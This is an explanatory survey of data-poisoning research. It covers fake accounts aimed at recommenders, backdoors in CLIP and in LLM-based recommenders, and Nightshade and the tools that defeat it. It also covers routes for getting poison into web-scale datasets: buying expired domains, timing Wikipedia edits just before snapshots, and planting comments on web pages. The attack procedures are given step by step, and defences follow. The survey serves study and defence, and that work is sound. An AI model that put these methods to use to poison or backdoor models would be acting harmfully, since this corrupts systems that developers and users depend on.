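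An invented example shows why the choice of fillers matters. Suppose ratings are in stars above or below average, there are only two tastes, thrillers and comedies, and $\lambda = 1$. Twenty thriller fans, with $x = (1,0)$, have rated a film, and their ratings average 0. The attacker adds five accounts that each rate it +2. If their fillers make them look like thriller fans, the film's first number becomes $10/(20+5+1)$, and its predicted rating among thriller fans rises by 0.38 stars. If they look like comedy fans, the film's second number becomes $10/(5+1)$, and its predicted rating among comedy fans rises by 1.67 stars, because no real comedy fan has rated it. This treats the users' taste numbers as fixed, although in practice they change too. The predicted ratings of a film with thousands of ratings from every kind of viewer would hardly change.

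Early attacks chose fillers at random or from popular items. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) optimised them instead in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They calculated how each fake rating changes the trained lists, much as Biggio and colleagues did for the SVM. They assumed the attacker knows all the real ratings, which makes the attack a worst case.

Minghong Fang, first author of the local model poisoning paper, developed similar attacks on recommenders with other colleagues. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) concerns systems that follow chains of users and the items they have rated. With fake accounts equal to 1% of the real ones, the attack got a target item recommended to up to 580 times as many real users. A ratio that large is possible only if the system recommended the item to almost nobody before the attack, so it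 is little guide to how well the attack would promote an item that is already well known. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), Fang, Gong and Liu returned to matrix factorisation. Finding the exact best fake ratings is too difficult, partly because ratings must be whole stars, so they used influence functions to identify the real users who most affect recommendations and optimised the attack for those users.

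In this research, the attacker usually controls at most a few per cent of accounts, but the attacker's share of ratings can be much smaller. If real users have rated 100 items each and each fake account rates 11, fake accounts equal to 1% of the real ones supply about 0.1% of the ratings.

Operators can easily find crude fakes by looking for accounts whose ratings differ too much from other people's, groups of accounts that resemble each other, or sudden bursts of top ratings for one item. Attackers can respond by rating filler items close to their average and spreading the accounts over time, and Li and colleagues included a version of their attack that imitates normal users. This disguise can weaken the attack, because the fillers that look natural are not always those that promote the target best. Strict filters also remove real people with unusual tastes. Requiring a purchase before each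 rating avoids this problem and raises the cost of every fake account.

In recommenders based on language models, attackers can also manipulate the text about each item. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, put trigger words in item titles and had fake users interact with those items. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make the model favour items with the trigger. Sellers normally write their own titles, so they could later add the trigger to a new product's title without more fake accounts.

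### Models that keep learning from a stream

Recommenders, spam filters and many security systems retrain regularly on recent data, so attackers get repeated chances to poison them. Attackers have tried to skew Gmail's spam filter, and users abused Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which, according to Cinà and colleagues, learned offensive statements from them.

Regular retraining also lets an attacker get past a filter in small steps. Suppose a network monitor raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's average. A flood that doubles normal traffic would set it off. But if the attacker first raises total traffic by 10% a week, no week triggers an alarm, and each becomes the baseline for the next. After six weeks, the average is 1.77 times its original level and the alarm threshold is 2.13 times that original level, so the flood no longer triggers an alarm.

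Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a more realistic version in *ANTIDOTE*. Their detector used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which network traffic usually varies, and raised an alarm when too much traffic fell outside them. The attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned flood, so that the retrained detector treated variation on that route as normal. In the slow version, called the boiling frog attack, the attacker increased the junk a little with each retraining period. Moderate amounts of junk substantially improved the attacker's chance of evading detection. A detector based on robust statistics, which limit how much extreme values can influence the chosen directions, was much less affected.

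Some models update after every example instead of every week, so the order of the examples matters. A simple case is a running average that gives each new value a weight of 1%:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.99\,\theta_t + 0.01\,z_t$$

A poisoned value $z_t$ retains 37% of its original influence after 100 more examples and less than 1% after 500. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, therefore distinguish between two aims. If the attacker cares only about the final model, a simple learner like this one is easiest to poison near the end of the stream. If the attacker wants to affect the model throughout the stream, they have to keep adding poison, which uses more of the budget and gives the operator more chances to notice.

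## Poisoning image–text and image-generation models

Image–text models learn from pictures on the web and the captions published with them. Whoever publishes a picture usually writes its caption too, so an attacker doesn't have to get past a person who assigns the labels, which takes much of the effort in a clean-label attack. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, was trained on 400 million such pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

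### How contrastive training works

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, the other turns a caption into a list $v$ of the same size, and both lists are scaled to length 1. The product $u \cdot v$ is then close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Contrastive training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, pulls the two vectors of each true pair together, and pushes the image away from the other captions in the batch. The loss is

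$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,u_j\cdot v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,u_k\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $j$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $j$, out of all the images. The learned parameter $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

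The finished model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. Alternatively, the developer can train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the image vectors of labelled examples. In both cases, a poisoned image network can cause errors in the classifier even if its developer never handled the poisoned data.

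### Three pairs in three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that an attacker can poison contrastive training with very little data. To have one photograph classified as a basketball, the attacker publishes it several times with different captions that mention basketballs. The captions differ because training can reconcile a mismatched pair by moving either the image vector or the caption vector, and moving one image vector is simpler than moving many caption vectors.

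Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image–caption pairs from the web. Poisoning three pairs, or 0.0001% of the dataset, made the model give a target image the attacker's chosen wrong label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of attempts. On a second dataset with 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

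Clean-label attacks on classifiers typically poison about 1% of the training data, but comparing that figure with the much lower rate Carlini and Terzis used exaggerates the weakness of contrastive training. The main difference is that the attacker writes the captions. Carlini and Terzis gave the target image false captions, which a clean-label attack does not allow. Their dataset also contained few images similar enough to the target to counteract those captions, and the models trained on it for 30 epochs. An attacker could even replace images already in a dataset by buying expired domains that its links still point to.

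A backdoor needs more poisoned examples because it has to work on any image. Carlini and Terzis put a small patch, covering about 0.5% of the picture, on 300 different images and gave them captions for the target class. These made up 0.01% of the dataset, and the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. The patch dominated the image vectors. The similarity between two random images rose from about 0.1 to 0.78 when both had the patch. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses concepts already present in the photos as the trigger instead of a patch, but its attacker controls the whole training process.

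With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset reached 2 million. Above some threshold, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share, probably because clean images don't contain the patch, so adding more of them doesn't train the model to ignore it. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a network with 1 million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis measured these effects by the similarity of patched images, because measuring misclassification would have required training far more models.

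### From a poisoned encoder to other systems

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, linear probes were vulnerable to targeted poisoning whenever the zero-shot classifier was. Backdoors carried over less predictably. They sometimes affected the zero-shot classifier but not the linear probe, and Carlini and Terzis do not determine why.

Image networks can also learn without captions, through contrastive training that teaches the network to represent two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops, in similar ways. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, describe an attack on this method that adds a trigger patch to unlabelled images of one category, such as dogs. Since one crop may show the patch and the other the dog, the network can learn to associate the two. Checking for false labels cannot reveal the attack because the images have no labels.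 The error appears only later, when someone trains a classifier on the network's output and it mistakes a picture of something else with the patch for a dog.

Chatbots that accept pictures usually contain an image encoder. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks on such models. BadVision makes the encoder represent any image containing a trigger as a picture the attacker chose, so the language model describes that picture instead. Shadowcast, which needs no trigger, poisons the training data so that the model mistakes images of one concept for another and writes about the wrong one.

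### Nightshade

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a caption. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the text. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that these models can be poisoned even though they train on hundreds of millions of images, which had seemed to put them out of reach, because most concepts appear in only a small share of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular set of 600 million image–text pairs, over 92% of the nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. The paper calls this concept sparsity. To corrupt what a model learns about dogs, an attacker's images have to compete only with the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

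The crude version of the attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, and needed 500 to 1,000 samples. Nightshade needs fewer and leaves the captions correct:

1. Choose a concept to attack, such as "dog", and an unrelated destination, such as "cat". Collect real dog photos whose captions are strongly about dogs.
2. Have a public image generator produce pictures of cats. These are the anchor images. They are typical cats and resemble each other, so all the poisoned samples push the model in the same direction. Ordinary pictures and captions vary so much that their effects partly cancel.
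3. Change each dog photo $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, so that its features match those of an anchor image $a$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta)-F(a)\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p\big)$$

4. Publish the altered photo with its original caption.

$F$ is the part of an image generator that extracts features. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, and the second term penalises changes above a limit $p$. The method resembles feature collision. It produces a picture that people see as a dog but the generator processes as a cat. Making each picture took 94 seconds on average.

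With 50 poisoned samples, the model failed to draw the requested concept in 70–80% of attempts, and with 200, it failed in more than 84%. The attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time when the attacker crafted 200 samples using a different model from the victim's. One poisoned model still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean samples.

These small counts depend on the set-up. Three of the four models Shan and colleagues tested were already trained, and they updated these on only 100,000 new pairs. If 0.1% of those pairs concern dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, there are only 100 clean dog samples, and 100 poisoned samples would equal them in number. In models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned samples required grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the samples related to the concept. The already trained models had originally been trained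 on an average of 986,000 such samples per concept. If the same proportion held at that size, poisoning one concept from scratch would take nearly 20,000 images. The CLIP backdoor, by contrast, depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their proportion. The difference makes sense because every additional clean picture of a dog counteracts Nightshade.

The damage spreads to related concepts, so a user can't avoid an attack on "dog" by asking for a "puppy". With 100 poisoned samples, the failure rate was 85% for the attacked concept, 76% for its nearest neighbours in the model's text representation, 22% for more distant ones and 5% for unrelated concepts, which is no worse than in a clean model. Shan and colleagues also found that attacking 250 concepts at once ruined pictures of almost everything, but 250 attacks with 100 samples each add 25,000 images to an update of 100,000, a poison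 rate of 20%.

### Glaze, and tools that remove the perturbations

The same group built Glaze, which many artists use alongside Nightshade, to protect an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a copy of a generator on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains that Glaze alters each picture to resemble, in feature space, a version of it in another style. The imitator's model then learns the wrong style. Glaze does not aim to damage the general model that everyone uses, and like unlearnable examples, it assumes that nearly all the training pictures are protected. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's perturbations for a Nightshade-style attack, they needed 800 samples. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that imitators can use artworks collected before the tool's release, and no update can fix this.

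Others soon found ways to remove the protection, such as noisy upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and then uses another model to restore it. After Glaze 2.0 appeared, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) repeated the test on one cartoonist's work and found that the update protected the images no better. *GLEAN* (2024) reports a claim that a further update, Glaze 2.1, is more resistant to such methods.

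Anyone can run protection tools such as Glaze and Nightshade. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used this access to generate protected pictures and train a model to recognise, estimate and subtract the perturbations. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

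A newer method doesn't need examples of the protection it removes. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image-editing models a short instruction to remove noise. This worked in eight case studies, and did better than LightShed against Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. They tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive their method. The case studies cover style imitation, deepfakes and watermarks, but not attacks on a general model, such as Nightshade.

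These results are serious for Glaze because an imitator has only a few pictures to clean. A company that scrapes a billion images would have to process all of them, which is much more expensive. Shan and colleagues also argue that detection would suit many artists, since a developer who discards every Nightshade image is in effect respecting their wish to be left out. LightShed weakens that argument by making the images usable again.

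### Logos without a trigger

An attacker may want to advertise rather than cause damage. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) automatically blends a logo into training images, for instance onto objects where it looks natural. A generator trained on these images learns to add the logo even when the prompt doesn't mention it, with no loss in image quality or in how well the image matches the prompt. The experiments used a large general image collection and small sets for teaching a model a particular style. The small sets seem the more practical route, because people share them freely and one person can supply every image. The attack doesn't fit the usual categories well. It affects ordinary prompts, as an availability attack does, but doesn't degrade the images, and it isn't a backdoor because it has no trigger.

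### Defences for paired data

The simplest check is whether a caption fits its picture. Dataset builders already use models like CLIP to score this and discard badly matched pairs, mainly to remove noise. In tests by Shan and colleagues, such a filter caught 89% of the crude cat-for-dog samples while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pairs. It caught only 47% of Nightshade samples, whose captions are correct, and removing those reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones barely helped either, because the captioning model also identified the poisoned images as dogs. Filtering CLIP's own training data this way also requires a CLIP model that is already clean.

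*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a defense that instead changes the training. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions and, in every third pass through the data, pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A deer image with a caption about trucks will then probably get one about deer, or at least not about trucks. RoCLIP also makes random changes to images and captions. On a million pairs, it reduced successful targeted attacks from 15 of 16 images to 2, and backdoor success from 78% to 0%. In a smaller test, each pass took about 6% longer. Much of the protection in that test came from the random changes, which on their own cut targeted success from 75% to 12.5%.

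The same researchers' second method, SafeCLIP, tries to keep suspicious pairs apart from the start:

1. Train the image and caption networks separately for five passes, so that a deer moves towards other deer and a truck caption towards other truck captions.
2. Train on all the pairs once, with very small steps.
3. Sort the pairs by similarity, and use the normal loss only on those that clearly match. Continue to train on the images and captions of the rest separately.
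4. After each pass, sort again and let slightly more pairs into the matching group.

SafeCLIP stopped all the targeted attacks on four datasets and kept backdoor success at or below 5%, with about the same accuracy as ordinary CLIP. RoCLIP lost nearly 10 percentage points of accuracy in the same test, although the earlier paper had reported little or no loss. The later test used RoCLIP's pool more often, to withstand more poison, and trained RoCLIP for half as many passes as the other methods, which may explain much of the difference. SafeCLIP's extra steps add computation equivalent to about 11 passes to the usual 48, or 23%.

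The largest dataset in these tests had 3 million pairs, less than 1% of what the original CLIP used. Both methods work by separating images from mismatched captions, so they offer little protection against a poisoned image with a true caption. Developers training image generators also can't adopt these methods directly, because image generators don't use the contrastive loss.

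## How poisoned content enters web-scale datasets and how it can be kept out

In most experiments so far, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. A real attacker needs a crawler (a program that visits and saves web pages) to collect the poison, which must then remain after text extraction and the developer's filtering. The attack's success therefore also depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that the poison reaches the training set.

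*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that raise the chance of poisoned content entering a dataset by exploiting the way maintainers distribute it. Some maintainers publish a snapshot, which is a copy of all the content at one time. Others publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the items from the original sites. A list saves the maintainer from storing hundreds of terabytes of images and from republishing other people's pictures. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of five billion image addresses and captions.

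### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can change after the list is compiled. If a domain's owner stops renewing it, anyone can register it and serve different images at every listed address on that domain. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images instead of the ones the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. Because the list is public, the attacker knows which addresses downloaders will visit. They don't need to know when, because they can keep serving the new images for as long as they keep the domain.

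Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets to find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy. They looked up each domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted it as expired if all four lookups failed. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also offered it at an ordinary price. The table's figures for buyable images and downloads are minimums.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
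|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
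| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The paper's main text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the same $1,000, perhaps because domain prices changed between versions. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection process.

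At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for no more than $60 a year by buying the domains that cost the least per image. That is about 41,000 images, far more than the few hundred that Carlini and Terzis needed to backdoor a model trained on a smaller dataset.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can use the list to choose domains by caption. To make a model label a picture as an apple, the attacker puts that picture at addresses whose captions mention apples. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of twenty target pictures and training a CLIP model on the result. The model gave six of ten pictures the intended wrong label. The other ten were harmless pictures meant to trigger an image generator's safety filter, and nine did. Each attack replaced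 about 0.00025% of the dataset's images, but the model was trained with all twenty attacks at once, which together replaced about 0.005%.

For each dataset, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains that had hosted some of its images, only to count downloads. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody outside the study received a poisoned image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's listed images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

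They also looked for earlier attacks by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, which belonged to a domain reseller and served an advert in place of every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 180 million of its images had changed and they could check only a few thousand domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

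An attacker can change a Wikipedia article for free, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Training sets, however, use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the English Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is online when the snapshot reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later. An attacker can therefore time an edit to land just before the article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

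A snapshot takes nearly a day, so the attacker has to predict when it will reach a given article. The estimate of how often this would work has five steps:

1. Find out when the snapshot starts. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes this live.
2. Work out when the previous snapshot reached the article. It must have been after the last edit that the snapshot includes and before the first edit that it misses. Several programs run in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further. The resulting estimate is at most 27 minutes off on average.
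3. Assume that the new snapshot will take as long to reach the article as the old one did. If $t_0$ is the start time and $t_i$ the time at which the snapshot reaches article $i$, the prediction is

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

which is usually correct to within about half an hour.

4. Measure how long bad edits last. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of the edits that someone later undid had stayed up for more than an hour.
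5. Choose how long before or after the predicted time to edit. An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, and one that comes too early gives other editors time to undo it.

For an adjustment $a$ to the predicted time, the average chance of success over $N$ articles is at least

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-r_i(a)\big)\,s_i(a)$$

Here $s_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time the snapshot could have reached the article, and 0 otherwise. $r_i(a)$ is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the latest such time. The best choice of $a$ gives 6.5%.

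This figure makes more sense as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the dataset, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,850 edits. It is often quoted as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but that would require a bad edit to every article, and Wikipedia would limit or block the accounts long before the end. The calculation could understate the chance because it treats every doubtful case as a failure and allows only one attempt per article. It could overstate the chance because Carlini and colleagues chose $a$ after seeing the data and took their reversal times from ordinary editing, whereas editors might react faster to thousands of similar edits. The researchers made no edits because they considered it unethical.

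Smaller editions of Wikipedia can be easier targets. Of the 35 other languages in the analysis, 22 had a higher success rate than English, and the rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller editions finish sooner and run more regularly, so an attacker can predict their timing more accurately. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Wikipedia has become a small part of the training data for large English models. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining corpus. Most of the rest of Dolma 3 comes from ordinary web pages.

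### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to add poisoned content to web pages that may be used for training. Many sites let visitors comment, and propagandists already use automated accounts to post the same message in many places. A campaign aimed at language models could do the same so that web crawlers collect its messages. The attacker wouldn't need to own any site or know which pages a developer will use.

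Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability with a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment captured}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

For the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that supplies nearly all of Dolma 3 and all of several other open corpora. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages.

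To measure how often planted comments survive text extraction, researchers took saved copies of web pages and replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, averaging about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the tool that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text. The tool tries to discard menus and other clutter, but it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The third factor combines three filters. Simple rules, for example on length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a writing-quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted comments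 in response to the filters' results, but this didn't significantly improve survival.

The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Other experiments have planted a backdoor in a language model with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the finished training set at 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt

$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx 190{,}000$$

pages. This assumes pages picked at random from the crawl, most of which have no comments at all. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 successful comments, since $0.719\times0.055$ is roughly 4%. They could also avoid pages in languages that the developer discards, which would save more.

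On the other hand, a page with comments is not necessarily open to new ones. In a second count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03%, and an attacker picking pages at random would need about 820,000. (The two counts are hard to reconcile. The second used half as many crawl files but found about sixty times as many pages with comments.)

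The estimate leaves out some obstacles. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, which ran WordPress, a popular website program, and allowed anonymous comments. Real sites often have spam filters and moderators, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that server-side protections against bots could make their estimate too high. The crawler would also have to revisit the page after the attacker commented and before anyone deleted the comment. The filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and a company's private filters could be stricter or looser.

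Reaching 0.13% would require an attempt on every page in the crawl, and the figure is a share of pages before filtering. Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 is a share of what remains after filtering, so Graf and colleagues' observation that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share is less informative than it looks.

### Why adverts fail as a route

Adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, and anyone can buy them in bulk, but Graf and colleagues found that they don't reach the training data. Advertising networks insert adverts with scripts, and Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Of more than a million advertising slots from the archive, 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert.

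Some crawlers do run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with such a crawler. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site. Browsers isolate these frames from the page, so the text extractor never saw their contents. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than anything an advertiser wrote.

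The result covers only adverts that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are part of the page's own text, so they could still enter a dataset, but a site owner normally approves each one, which makes them harder to place in large numbers.

### Hashes against changed content

A maintainer can protect a list of addresses by adding a cryptographic hash for each item, which is a short string computed from the file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The downloader computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the hash doesn't match the one in the list.

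Publishing a hash of each file stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker changed the file and people who download the file check it against the hash. It does not stop frontrunning or planted comments, because the poison is already in the data when the maintainer records the hash.

The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. An image was still available at 2.9 million of them, but only 1.1 million images had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, but most changes that alter a hash are harmless, such as resizing, cropping or saving in another format. Checking hashes would therefore cut the dataset to a third of its original size. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly,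 would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets in the table added hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and they report that many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

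The reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked those protections.

A developer who needs to keep more of the images could instead check again, after download, whether each one matches its caption. LAION used such a test when it built LAION-400M, but that test doesn't cover images an attacker substitutes later. Repeating it should catch many crude swaps, such as an unrelated picture paired with a caption about apples, but would miss images crafted to fool the model doing the checking.

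### Slower and less predictable snapshots

Frontrunning depends on knowing when the snapshot will reach an article, so one defence is to take the articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect 89.5% of English Wikipedia articles if the snapshot lasted 24 hours, because a bad edit stays up for 2.5 hours on average. The attacker would still have about a 10% chance per edit, more than the 6.5% estimated for the timed attack. But the two calculations use different assumptions, and the 6.5% is a lower bound, so they don't show how much random ordering would help.

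Delaying the snapshot's release looks more promising. Wikipedia could wait a day after taking the snapshot, then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the share of bad edits left in the snapshot from about a half to a tenth. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

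Neither measure would catch an edit that looks reasonable to a human editor, and articles that few people watch would remain exposed. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots. Delay would also do little against planted comments on unmoderated sites.

### Ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original

Most crawled text has no earlier version to trust and no editor to undo changes. Graf and colleagues suggest several measures for such text but don't test them.

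The most direct defense against poisoned comments is to separate comments from the rest of the page when extracting the text. A developer could then drop them or filter them more strictly, instead of letting them through because the article above them is good. On news sites and blogs, this would stop most comment poisoning and lose little useful text. On forums and question-and-answer sites, visitors' posts are the main content, so a developer would have to keep them or lose the page.

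Developers could also compare crawls of the same page from different times and flag pages where visitors have added text. If a whole site suddenly changed, the comparison might also reveal that the domain has a new owner, which would help against the text version of split-view poisoning. But every active discussion gains text between crawls, so a flag could only be a reason to look more closely. The comparison would also miss a page that the attacker wrote and never changed.

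Website owners can reduce the first factor in the HalfLife estimate by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating comments. Individual owners have little reason to do this to protect language models, though they may want less spam. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in the second count, so stricter default settings there could have a large effect.

Carlini and colleagues also propose checking for consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. This makes poisoning a dataset more expensive, because an attacker would need to buy more than one or two domains. A consensus check would work badly against a comment campaign, which fakes consensus by posting the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites. It would also remove true information that few sites publish.

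### Signed records, dataset hubs and contractors

A dataset can also change after the maintainer releases it and before training starts, for example on a download site or in the developer's own storage. The standard protection is a signed manifest, in which the maintainer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and an attacker who changes the list can't produce a valid new signature without the key.

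The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance recommends that whoever changes the data sign the change, and that the developer store the history in a record that people can add to but not rewrite. It also recommends that the developer verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. This would stop an intruder who alters stored files. An insider with a valid key could still add poison, but the record would show who had done it.

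Signatures don't show whether content was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it. A poisoned page recorded in the manifest will still pass verification. Records of origin are useful in that case, because a developer who discovers one poisoned sample can use them to find everything else from the same source.

On dataset hubs, where people upload datasets for others to use, a hash listed beside a file doesn't protect against someone who takes over the uploader's account, because they can replace both. A signature would reveal the swap as long as the developer got the public key elsewhere, but it would not help if the original uploader was the attacker. Hubs also make it easy to build new datasets from old ones, which spreads any poison further. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the billion-image datasets in full and instead use smaller collections drawn from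 them. At least two popular collections consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

Data contractors pose a different problem because they create the samples, often the answers and ratings used in post-training. A hash or signature only confirms that the work arrived unaltered. What helps here is independent duplication. Suppose 5% of a company's raters work for an attacker. If one rater judges each item, the attacker decides 5% of the ratings. If three raters chosen at random judge each item and the majority wins, the attacker decides only those with at least two dishonest raters:

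$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.7\%$$

This costs three times as much, and it fails if a single dishonest contractor supplies all three raters. It also doesn't work directly for written answers, which have no majority, so someone else would have to review them.

The guidance suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. Such a certificate may encourage care and help assign blame later, but it provides little protection against poison the supplier hasn't noticed.

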